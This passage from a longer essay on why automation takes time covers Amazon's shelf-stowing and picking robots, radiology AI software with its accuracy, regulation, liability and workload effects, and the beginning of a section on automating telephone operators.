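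Several teams ran into trouble that had little to do with grasping. One promising robot got a layout that made its arm turn until the vacuum hose wound around it. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to shield the cameras from the hall's lights. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag and sometimes without one, which greatly affected the vision software. These typical long-tail problems arose even with only 25 products and a lightly filled shelf.

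Amazon ran the contest twice more. In 2016 it added a stowing task, and the winning robot, from Delft University of Technology, picked about 100 items an hour but failed on about one in six. In 2017 the organisers kept half the products secret until shortly before each run so teams could not prepare for them. An Australian team won with Cartman, a cheap machine whose gripper moves along straight rails.

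The robots had more than tripled their speed in one year, so progress looked rapid. In 2016, Correll and colleagues had already judged that existing or near-future technology could plausibly automate this kind of work, perhaps sooner than many other jobs people wanted robots to do.

### Why a full shelf is harder

A real Amazon shelf differs from the contest shelf in several ways, and each makes the others worse. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, describes how these differences affect a robot that has to put things away.

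One warehouse holds more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time. Amazon's records give only approximate weights and dimensions, and often nothing about shape, colour or softness. Engineers therefore cannot prepare the robot for each product the way the 2015 teams did.

Clutter also makes picking harder. Amazon packs its bins tightly because space costs money, and it scatters each product across many pods so that two stations seldom need the same pod at once. In 2015 a book stood free on the shelf, and a robot could grip it and pull it out. On a real shelf, other items hold the book in place and cover the surfaces the gripper needs, so the robot has to loosen the book before it can grasp it.

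Engineers usually program an industrial arm to avoid contact with anything except its target, but a stowing robot has to push neighbouring items aside to make a gap. The robot cannot tell from a camera image how far a bag of clothes will squash, so it has to press on the bag to find out, and notice in time if the bag folds around its tool instead of moving.

Pods sway when robots carry them, so Amazon stretches elastic bands of thin white mesh, 5 centimetres wide, across the front of each bin to stop things falling out. The bands are never in quite the same place, they interfere with ordinary depth cameras, and something has to hold them open while an item goes in. Rebuilding the warehouse for robots that carry shelves therefore made it harder to build a robot that fills them.

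All of this has to happen quickly. The people stowing on the same floor as Amazon's robots averaged one item every 15 seconds. A robot that took another look or pushed more gently would make fewer mistakes but fall behind.

### How the stowing machine works

Amazon's workers stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year. Hudson and colleagues set out to build a machine that could stow 80 percent of the items in a warehouse at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day. They divided the job among several simpler devices instead of imitating a pair of human hands.

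1. A person takes items out of totes and places them one at a time on a conveyor, which delivers them to three robot stations. Each station stores its items in a wall of 32 slots.
2. When a pod arrives, four pairs of cameras photograph it. The engineers trained the vision software on images with and without the bands, many of them synthetic, so that it estimates the depth of each bin as if the bands were absent.
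3. The software estimates how much space the robot could make in each bin. It then chooses a combination of item, bin and movement by weighing the chance of success against the time needed.
4. A foam disc presses on the chosen item and turns it to the right angle. The gripper has two paddles with a small conveyor belt on each, so the item rides into the gripper and nothing has to pick it up.
5. A second robot hooks the elastic bands out of the way.
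6. If the bin needs more room, the gripper slides a thin aluminium plank inside and pushes the contents sideways, measuring the force as it goes. The belts then feed the item into the gap. If the gap is too small, the item goes back to the wall for another try.

The design follows Kiva's approach on a smaller scale. The engineers couldn't remove the clutter or the bands, but they removed nearly everything else that makes handling difficult, including the grasp. The plank also keeps the new item from rubbing against its neighbours, which would damage many items.

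### What went wrong in 100,000 attempts

By 2025 the robots had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. Human reviewers then checked the outcomes of the latest 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After making space with the plank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Not stowed, item kept for another try | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
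| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

The robot needed the plank in about a fifth of its attempts, but those attempts produced about half of the failures that only wasted time and 40 percent of the defects. Contact is a large part of the difficulty.

Of the 4,830 defects, 3,767 were items that fell on the floor, which Amazon calls "amnesty", and 244 were damaged goods. Most of the rest were items left in untidy positions, such as hanging out of the bin, that could cause trouble once the pod moved. In 4.8 percent of all stows, the hook failed to clear the bands completely. These stows accounted for 19 percent of the drops, since a band can catch an item and fling it back out like a slingshot. The robot still attempted them because 60 percent succeeded. Thin and soft items also caused problems. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid to the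 floor, and the force sensors gave too little warning to stop it.

Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage. Books were the next largest source, at 14 percent, because their pages can fold back against a neighbouring item. Crushed lightweight boxes made up 10 percent, since the gripper squeezed everything with the same force. At a damage rate of 0.24 percent, the machines would damage roughly 30 million items a year if they made 80 percent of Amazon's 14 billion annual stows. Hudson and colleagues warn that a system like theirs is commercially viable only if damage is very rare.

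They argue that the academic contests had neglected drops and damage. That is a little unfair to the 2015 organisers, who deducted three points for a dropped target and five for a damaged item. But a correct pick earned between 10 and 20 points, so a risky attempt was usually worthwhile. In a warehouse, a drop can cost far more than a successful stow saves.

The contests had also left out the need to place items so that someone else can find them later. Amazon's rules require every item to be visible from the front of the bin, so items should stand side by side, not one behind another, and books should have their titles facing out. Stowers therefore have to coordinate with workers they never meet, which rules out some of the easiest ways to fill a shelf, such as pushing a new item in front of the old ones.

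In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor averaged 243. In a separate, shorter test, a single robot station averaged 308 an hour with the ordinary software and 326 with software trained on earlier stows to predict which choices were likely to fail. The March figure is the better guide to everyday work because it covers a whole month and probably includes stoppages and awkward pods that the short test missed.

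### The labour sum

The person who feeds the machine picks items out of a jumbled tote, a task close to the one robots faced in the 2015 contest. They also check for damage, opened boxes and expired dates, reject liquids and other unsuitable goods, and lay each item on the conveyor with its shortest side upright. Some of this takes tacit knowledge, such as noticing that a box looks wrong. Hudson and colleagues deliberately kept a person in this role to check quality and solve problems.

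The calculation below gives the labour saved on 1,000 items if the machine reaches its design goal of accepting 80 percent of them and one person feeds three robots.

By hand: 1,000 ÷ 243 ≈ 4.1 hours.

With the machine: 800 ÷ (3 × 224) + 200 ÷ 243 ≈ 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 hours.

So the machine halves the labour, even though each robot is slower than a person. The Independent reports Amazon's claim that a person working with its Vulcan robots is three times as quick. The calculation gives a similar figure for the items the machine accepts, 672 an hour per worker, or 2.8 times the human rate. People stow the other 20 percent at the old speed, which brings the overall gain down to about two. Accepting fewer items would reduce the gain more than slowing the robots a little. If the machine accepted only 60 percent of items, the job would take 2.5 hours.

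This calculation favours the machine. It assumes the feeder can inspect and place an item every 5.4 seconds, hour after hour, and it leaves out the time people spend handling exceptions. The machine produced 4,830 defects for 85,859 correct stows, so 800 stows would bring about 45 defects, most of them items on the floor. The labour saving of about 126 minutes would vanish if each defect took a person 2.8 minutes to put right. Picking a toy off the floor may take seconds, but doing it inside a working robot station and checking whether the toy is still fit to sell could easily take longer. Human stowers make mistakes too, so the real break-even point is somewhat higher. Even so, the estimate shows why Hudson and colleagues now put reducing defects ahead of speed.

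Amazon also has a more modest use for the machine, which is to fill only the top rows of bins. The highest bins are about 2.4 metres up, and workers need a ladder to reach them. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled the top rows, the people working on the rest would stow 4.5 percent faster and never have to climb. Avoiding the ladder would also make the work safer.

### Vulcan and Blue Jay

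Fortune's *Amazon is rolling out a robot with a sense of touch* (2025) reported that Amazon showed its touch-sensitive robots to the public in May 2025 under the name Vulcan. A separate version picks items from bins with a suction cup, using a camera to avoid pulling out neighbouring items as well. Amazon uses it mainly for the highest and lowest bins and leaves the middle ones, which are more comfortable to reach, to people.

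Amazon began installing the picking robot in October 2024. According to 具身志's summary of the engineers' account, the software sent the robot 6,561 requests between January and March 2025, all of which it had already screened as suitable for a robot. The robot tried to extract the item 5,157 times and succeeded 4,690 times, a success rate of 90.9 percent per attempt but only 71.5 percent per request. Three-quarters of the unfulfilled requests ended before the robot tried to pull the item out, usually because it could not clear the bands or find a safe way to take hold. The software passed about 19 percent of all requests to people for those reasons.

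These handovers need no supervisor, so unsupervised picking from Amazon's fabric shelves dates from October 2024 at the earliest. But for each handover, the carrying robots have to take the pod away and bring it to a human station, so a single item that a suction cup can't hold may require moving an entire shelf twice. The extra trips can cause congestion on the warehouse floor.

Robin, an Amazon arm that lifts sealed packages off a conveyor, had a success rate of 93.7 percent with its best method in a 2023 test, only slightly higher than Vulcan's 90.9 percent per attempt. Yet Robin had handled more than two billion packages by then, and was working in dozens of warehouses in late 2024, when ABC News' *As Amazon expands use of warehouse robots* described Amazon's newer robots as still in testing or not widely in use. When Robin misses a parcel, it can often try again. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction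 Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) distinguishes failures with unpacked goods by their consequences. A failed pick that leaves the item undamaged in its tote does little harm, but a fallen item may need a person or block another robot, and picking up two items at once causes errors further along the line. So a success rate is a poor guide to how soon a robot will be useful, unless the consequences of its failures are also known.

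Amazon announced another handling system, Blue Jay, in October 2025. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's news site, presented it as a way to coordinate several robot arms. An update to the announcement on 25 February 2026 said that Amazon was no longer using Blue Jay in its operations but would use the underlying technology in other projects. Amazon gave no reason in the update, so Blue Jay is weak evidence about what makes handling difficult. The reason could as easily have been cost or the layout of the buildings as dropped goods.

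### Amazon's hiring plans

Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026, according to 具身志, which cites the company's second-quarter results call. Leaked documents revealed its longer-term plans in October 2025. Mossalgue (2025), in *Amazon's massive robot hiring spree*, says the company aims to automate 75 percent of operations and replace more than half a million workers by 2033. The New York Times, which broke the story, described most of these workers as people Amazon would avoid hiring while its sales doubled. That is much less drastic than dismissing half a million employees, though it would still matter a great deal to people hoping for those jobs.

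Amazon's record so far fits job growth better than job replacement. It had fewer than 100,000 employees when it bought Kiva and has nearly 1.6 million now, as its executives like to point out. GeekWire quotes its chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, on removing "menial, mundane, and repetitive" tasks while leaving judgement to people. But robots that carry shelves speed up the people who handle goods, so cheaper delivery and rising sales can create more of that work. A robot arm that handled the goods itself would leave people much less of the added work, so the past decade is a poor guide to how such arms would affect jobs.

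### Touch and reliability

Liability explains little of the delay in automating the handling of goods. When a robot drops a jar in an Amazon warehouse, the company can usually just replace the jar. Amazon needs no special permit to install a robot arm, although ordinary workplace safety rules apply. It also has plenty of money and 14 billion stows a year to learn from. Still, nine years passed between the first contest and Vulcan's first picks, and the robot then needed help with more than a quarter of the requests the software had chosen for it.

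Most of the failures happened in ordinary conditions, so they are evidence that the core task itself is hard. Every bin has bands, bins are normally crowded, and Amazon has always sold books. "Take the item and put it in the bin" sounds like a small task because people's hands adjust to slippery, soft or trapped objects without much thought, which is another case of Moravec's paradox.

The physical core of the task left out keeping items findable and the judgement of the person who feeds the machine. The engineers turned the rules about visibility into fairly simple constraints on where an item may go, and they left the judgement to the feeder. Neither is the main thing now holding the stowing machine back. Hudson and colleagues single out defects, and they think fixing the remaining long tail of drops will require the robot to watch an item as it goes in as well as feel it.

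If the physical core of the task was the main obstacle, robot arms that handle single items should spread quickly once they drop and damage few enough of them. Amazon's plan to double its number of arms in 2026 is consistent with that, but the total would also include arms that move sealed parcels. Stronger evidence would be Amazon giving robots the middle shelves, where people work fastest and don't need a ladder.

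## Radiology: software that reads scans and the work around it

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical imaging, studies an X-ray or a three-dimensional CT or MRI scan on a screen and writes a report on it. The scan is already a digital file and the report is text, so software that reads scans does not have to deal with traffic or crowded shelves. Hospitals also keep large archives of old scans with their reports, which developers need to train a machine-learning system. Judged by this core task alone, radiologists should have been among the first professionals to lose their work to software.

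### Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist best known for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to The New Republic, he said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down.

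Both deadlines have passed. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In March 2026 a radiology job board listed 4,333 openings, which took 130 days on average to fill. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One of them helped develop an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist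 will not be with you soon* (2025).

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was riskier than his forecast. An American doctor needs a preliminary year and four years of radiology training after medical school, so anyone who began in 2016 finished in about 2021. If the programmes, which have roughly 1,000 posts a year, had stopped admitting people in 2016, the country would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists. That is more than the number of openings on that job board. The radiology trainee who wrote the New Republic essay knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

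Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he gave the software another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he told the New York Times he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He gave his fullest explanation in a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had been "way early" because cheaper reading leads hospitals to order more scans and because he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job only interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

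The most famous forecast about radiology rested on one unusual radiologist, whose job really did consist of reading scans. Others in the room found the forecast convincing too. The economist Joshua Gans recalls finding the argument compelling, although he and his co-authors later listed five roles that people would keep, including choosing which image to take and overriding the machine.

### An earlier generation of software

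Hinton's audience had a precedent in a proposal the radiologist Gwilym Lodwick made in the early 1960s. He wanted a library of diagnostic programs that would make any competent radiologist the equal of an international expert, according to The Gradient's *Why Skin Lesions are Peanuts and Brain Tumors Harder Nuts*. By the 1990s companies were selling a modest version for mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. The software, called computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check.

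In controlled trials, radiologists who used the software did better than those who did not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved it in 1998. In 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began paying $7 extra for each screening mammogram read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using such software on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

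Researchers then analysed 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 of 200,000 women at 43 ordinary clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. Doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software carried out 20 percent more biopsies (removing tissue for testing) but found no more cancers. In a review of other studies, the software led doctors to call back 10 percent more women for further tests without raising the number of cancers found, while a second human reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced the callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for using the software in 2018.

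An experiment published in 2004 suggests one reason. Twenty breast-screening specialists read a set of films with the computer's marks and found barely half of the cancers. A different group read the same films without the marks and found 68 percent. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups of readers. But it was widest on films where the software had missed the cancer, which suggests that doctors took unmarked films to be clean.

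Screening mammograms are routine work, so the software's poor marks on them are evidence that it struggles with the core task of reading scans. How doctors respond to those marks is a separate problem. Better software would make that problem rarer but also harder to notice.

### Why good test scores did not carry over

The new generation of software scored much better from the start. CheXNet, a 2017 neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But the comparison covered only pneumonia, one of the 14 conditions labeled in the images. Such contests are also limited, according to The Gradient, because radiologists' own opinions often define the right answer. A model can match radiologists on that kind of test but can hardly beat them by much. Showing that software detects what doctors miss requires an independent check,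 such as a biopsy.

Most products still look for a single finding in a single type of scan, such as a rib fracture on a chest CT, while a radiologist has to look for everything. A hospital could run dozens of models on every scan, but their false alarms would add up. Suppose 50 models each correctly clear 95 percent of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. A healthy patient would then have about an 8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of getting through all 50 without a false alarm. According to Works in Progress, about 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that American hospitals take.

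That limit has begun to weaken. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes software in development that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. In September the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that uses a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Both products leave the final reading to a doctor.

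Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two American institutions and tested it at a third. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network scored the one with pneumonia higher 93.1 percent of the time at the training institutions and 81.5 percent at the new one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The network could also tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. About a third of the images from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the other, so recognising the hospital helped the network guess the diagnosis at those two hospitals but not elsewhere.

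Developers could catch this by testing at many sites, but they often don't. Of the products cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital.

Test collections usually exclude the harder cases by leaving out scans that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle, and keeping those on which two or three experts agree. In a 2022 study, software for detecting pneumonia did worse when the disease was mild, or when the patient had fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, which look similar. None of these conditions is rare, so the software struggles with ordinary cases as well as unusual ones. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks in the image.

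Test scores are also a poor guide to how well people read scans in practice. In one study of 27 mammogram readers, the correlation between their performance on a standard test set and on real patients was essentially zero.

A 2011 review found that clinicians were 26 percent more likely to make a wrong decision when a system gave them bad advice than when they had no system. In Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines software that finds 95 percent of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90 percent. If their misses were independent, the two together would overlook only 0.5 percent of nodules. But the radiologist gets that benefit only by accepting the software's good suggestions, rejecting its bad ones and continuing to search the places it left unmarked. Nina Kottler, who oversees AI at a radiology company, suggests watching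 for doctors who accept 99 results in 100 from software that is right 95 times in 100.

Some of what a radiologist uses to make those decisions isn't in the image. For *Invisible to Machines* (2024), Anichini, Natali and Cabitza spent 18 months interviewing and observing radiologists at hospitals and screening centres. They found that radiologists judge whether an anomaly is a disease partly from the patient's circumstances and tacit knowledge of what matters in practice. Developers can supply the medical history by connecting the software to the patient's record. It is less clear how they would supply a sense of which harmless anomalies are worth mentioning to a worried patient.

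### The Swedish trial

The best evidence that software can now help in ordinary practice comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software marked suspicious areas and scored every mammogram for risk, then sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

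The radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for the usual pairs, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, found between screenings, were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown 44 percent fewer readings with AI.

This trial avoids most of the problems above. The women were ordinary participants in a screening programme, so nobody had removed the difficult images, and they were randomly assigned to groups. Unlike the older products, which gave radiologists extra marks to check on every film, this software decided how many radiologists should read each scan.

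But all of the saving came from dropping a second reader. Cutting two readings by 44 percent leaves about 1.1 per mammogram, and at least one radiologist still read every woman's scan. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so the same design would save them no readings, and the software would have to replace that radiologist to save labour.

Femtech Insider reports that a larger German study of 460,000 women at 12 centres, published in 2025, found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI and had less work. Vara, the Berlin company whose software the centres used, calls it the largest study of its kind to follow patients forward in time. The women were not randomly assigned, so the Swedish trial is stronger evidence on detection.

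### Who answers for a missed cancer

The FDA regulates imaging software differently depending on whether it assists a doctor or works autonomously. Assistive software sorts or marks scans, and a licensed doctor must still read each one and sign the report. Its maker only has to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market. Autonomous software issues the result itself, and its maker must also show that it will reject scans that are blurred, come from an unusual machine, or are outside what it can read reliably. The FDA requires more of autonomous software because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

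Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software sign the report would lose that payment.

Legal liability is another obstacle to automating radiology. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Insurers worry more about software than about doctors because one defect affects every hospital that uses the product. According to Works in Progress, standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, with "no indemnity" for diagnoses software makes by itself. One insurer, Berkley, has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion".

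The exception is an eye test. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. The FDA cleared it in 2018 to give a result without a doctor reading the image. Its rules are strict:

- The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the condition.
- The clinic must supply two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, centred on the macula, the part of the retina used for detailed vision.
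- If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the image, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, also carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse a clinic for damages from a wrong reading, provided the clinic followed those rules. The company accepted the liability only after narrowing the task until it could predict the risk. It helped that the test covers only one question and that doubtful cases are simply referred.

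The Gradient lists a 2016 paper in which a network matched eye doctors at grading retinal photographs, so unsupervised operation came only about two years after convincing results on the core task. But IDx-DR hardly replaces a radiologist, since eye doctors, not radiologists, examine retinas.

European regulators have gone further with X-rays. Oxipit's ChestLink received European safety certification in 2022. According to The Verge Today, it sends out reports on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and passes all the others to a radiologist. In Britain, behold.ai said it had clearance for something similar in 2020, but the health authorities still required a radiologist to check every decision. In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for software that may report clearly normal mammograms alone, while at least one radiologist reads the rest, according to AuntMinnieEurope's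 *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

ChestLink and Vara automate the healthy cases, whereas the American eye test looks for a disease. That makes commercial sense because most scans are normal. Vara puts the figure at about 97 percent for breast screening, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. But automating the healthy cases also makes mistakes harder to discover. A radiologist who checks a false alarm finds the error within days, but nobody rechecks a scan that the software has marked normal, and a missed tumour may take a year or more to appear. Vara's certification therefore includes a system that monitors each site's daily results and any change of X-ray equipment.

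Autonomous reading remains rare, even where it is permitted. Vara (2026) says more than half of Germany's breast-screening programme runs on its software, at over 250,000 screenings a month, but that covers all uses, including those in which radiologists read every image. In the United States, the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI devices by early 2026, three-quarters of them for radiology. A 2024 estimate found that 48 percent of American radiologists used some form of AI. Nearly all of this AI is assistive. Whether the software detects something or gives an uncertain result, the case goes to the radiologist who would have read the scan anyway.

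### What if reading took no time?

Hinton was also wrong about the rest of the job. For *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), a trained observer followed 14 radiologists around three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours in the autumn of 2012. The radiologists spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images. They also planned and supervised scans, carried out procedures, taught, and advised other doctors, who interrupted them about six times an hour. Software that reads scans does none of this coordination, and more than four-fifths of these interactions directly affected a patient's care at the time.

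Suppose reading takes a share r of the working day and AI makes it free, while the number of scans grows by a fraction g and all the other work grows in step. Total hours become

(1 − r) × (1 + g).

If r is 36 percent and software does all of the reading, 64 percent of the work remains. If the number of scans then rises by 60 percent, radiologists' total hours come to 0.64 × 1.6, or about 102 percent of what they were before.

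Between 2000 and 2008, as American hospitals replaced film with digital images, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 percent. At one Vancouver hospital, the switch raised radiologists' productivity within a year by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT. The median wait for an X-ray report on patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors ordered more scans when they could get results sooner, and whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which making a service cheaper or faster can increase its use so much that the total work grows.

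Digital images and faster scanners both contributed, and demand has kept growing since. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) found that the night and weekend workload at a Dutch hospital quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, mostly because of CT, although the number of ordinary X-rays fell. A rise of 60 percent is therefore plausible, but cheaper reading would not necessarily produce it.

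The 36 percent figure for time spent reading images is the weaker number. A reader of the Works in Progress essay objected that the rest of the day included teaching, meals and the work of interventional radiologists, who treat patients with needles and catheters while watching the images and are not usually the radiologists people talk about replacing with AI. The objection is partly wrong. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports that the study excluded interventional radiologists. But the radiologists it did include spent 10.9 percent of their time on image-guided procedures (Health Imaging, *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*) and 7.1 percent on personal time.

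A fairer base excludes both non-clinical time and procedures. The study counts 87.7 percent of the day as clinical work, which leaves out personal time and, presumably, teaching and meetings. Subtracting procedures leaves 76.8 percent. Reading is 36.4 ÷ 76.8, or about 47 percent of the remaining work. If reading took no time and the number of scans rose by 60 percent, total hours would fall to 84 percent of the old level. A British estimate gives nearly the same share. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology business intelligence for service planning and workforce modelling* (2020) suggests that a typical diagnostic radiologist may spend only 40 percent of planned time on reporting and 10 to 20 percent on procedures, which makes reading 44 to 50 percent of non-procedural work.

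Radiologists outside teaching hospitals may spend far more of their day reading scans, so Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, tested his model with reading taking up 80 percent of the day.

| Reading's share of the work | Hours left if reading is free | Hours after 60% more scans | Rise in scans needed to restore the old hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.4% (whole day in Vancouver) | 64% | 102% | 57% |
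| 47.4% (clinical work without procedures) | 53% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% (Langlotz's test for busy reading practices) | 20% | 32% | 400% |

The comforting result depends heavily on how much of a radiologist's job is reading scans. If software read scans for free, no likely growth in demand would make up for the work lost by someone who reads them all day, like Hinton's student.

AI won't soon eliminate the work of reading scans, though. Langlotz estimates the effect of 15 kinds of AI tool, using published evidence where it exists and his own judgement elsewhere. He projects that radiologists would need 33 percent fewer hours in five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Most of the saving comes from software that drafts reports and software that clears normal X-rays and mammograms without a doctor. He expects growth in imaging to more than offset the saving, but that looks optimistic on his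 own figures. Offsetting a 33 percent cut takes 49 percent more work, and he cites a near doubling of CT and MRI volumes over a decade, which is about 41 percent in five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose only 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. However, Langlotz says his projection is probably the upper end of what AI will do, and the current shortage of radiologists could absorb a modest fall in hours without anyone losing a job.

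Growing demand also helps radiologists least where the software is best, as in mammography. Screening programmes invite women at fixed intervals, so making mammograms cheaper to read doesn't give women a reason to have more of them.

### Mitchell Katz and the radiologists

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel of hospital executives that "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* describes his proposal for AI to do the first reading, particularly of mammograms, and for radiologists to check only the scans it flagged. He expected "major savings" and better access to screening, and asked the other executives why they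 weren't pressing New York to change its rules.

Two of them supported him. Sandra Scott, who runs a Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, called the idea a "game-changer". David Lubarsky of Westchester Medical Center said that his system's AI is wrong in only about 3 of every 10,000 negative results for women not at high risk.

That figure needs a comparison. Suppose 60 in every 10,000 women screened have cancer. A useless program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only 60 times in 10,000. Missing three of the 60 would mean catching 95 percent, far above the 80.5 percent that radiologists with AI caught in Sweden. Westchester's software may be that good, but it is more likely that women at lower risk have fewer cancers to miss, or that the count leaves out tumours that surfaced later.

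Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that any use of AI without a radiologist would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, objected on 6 April that AI should strengthen doctors' judgement, not replace it. Six days later, Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, attacked the financial case at a conference. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that radiologists' labour is under 1 percent of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing them all would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years.

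Brunner's calculation counters the claim about money but not the one about access. A hospital that can't fill a radiology post may care less about the salary than about the women waiting for results. Suhail's claim is too strong for mammograms, and six months later European regulators certified roughly the arrangement Katz had described. Katz's claim is also too strong, because clearing normal mammograms and simple X-rays would still leave radiologists with CT and MRI scans, procedures and phone calls. Both sides also have a financial interest, since the executives pay the radiologists' salaries.

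Better accuracy would not settle who is responsible for a diagnosis. In *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for Rad AI, which sells report-writing software to radiologists, argues that the chain of accountability disappears along with the radiologist, leaving the hospital, the remaining doctors and the software company to dispute who is at fault. Digital Diagnostics settled that question for its eye test by agreeing to pay, but Seth says the companies that sell radiology software explicitly disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis.

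## Telephone operators: a simple task that took decades to automate

Software for radiologists has to interpret difficult images, and American rules require a doctor's signature for most readings. Telephone switching had neither problem. The core of the task was joining two wires so that two people could talk, and a mistake usually meant only a wrong number and a few lost seconds for the caller. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine for this in 1889 and patented it in March 1891. Yet AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in November 1919 and converted its last exchange in June 1978.

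Neither danger nor perception can explain the delay in automating telephone operators' work, so it is a good case for studying interdependence, the degree to which changing one task forces changes in the tasks around it.

### What an operator did

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, describe operators' work using a 1947 government report and AT&T's own records. Every subscriber's line ran to a local exchange. When a caller wanted a connection, a light came on in front of an "A" operator, who asked for the number. She sometimes completed the call herself, but usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other person and plugged in the final wire. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a B operator handled 800 to 1,000.

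The A operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket used for billing. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls, and helped people who had dialled a dead number or lost their connection. In an emergency, a caller could tell the operator what was wrong.

### How an automatic exchange works

Strowger's first telephones had two buttons, according to EBSCO, a library database company. Callers pressed each up to nine times to give a two-digit number, and the exchange could serve 99 telephones. Later versions used a rotary dial and longer numbers. In an exchange with 10,000 lines, a call to 2537 went like this:

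1. The caller lifts the receiver, and the exchange connects the line to a free selector, a switch with an arm that moves up and around past rows of contacts.
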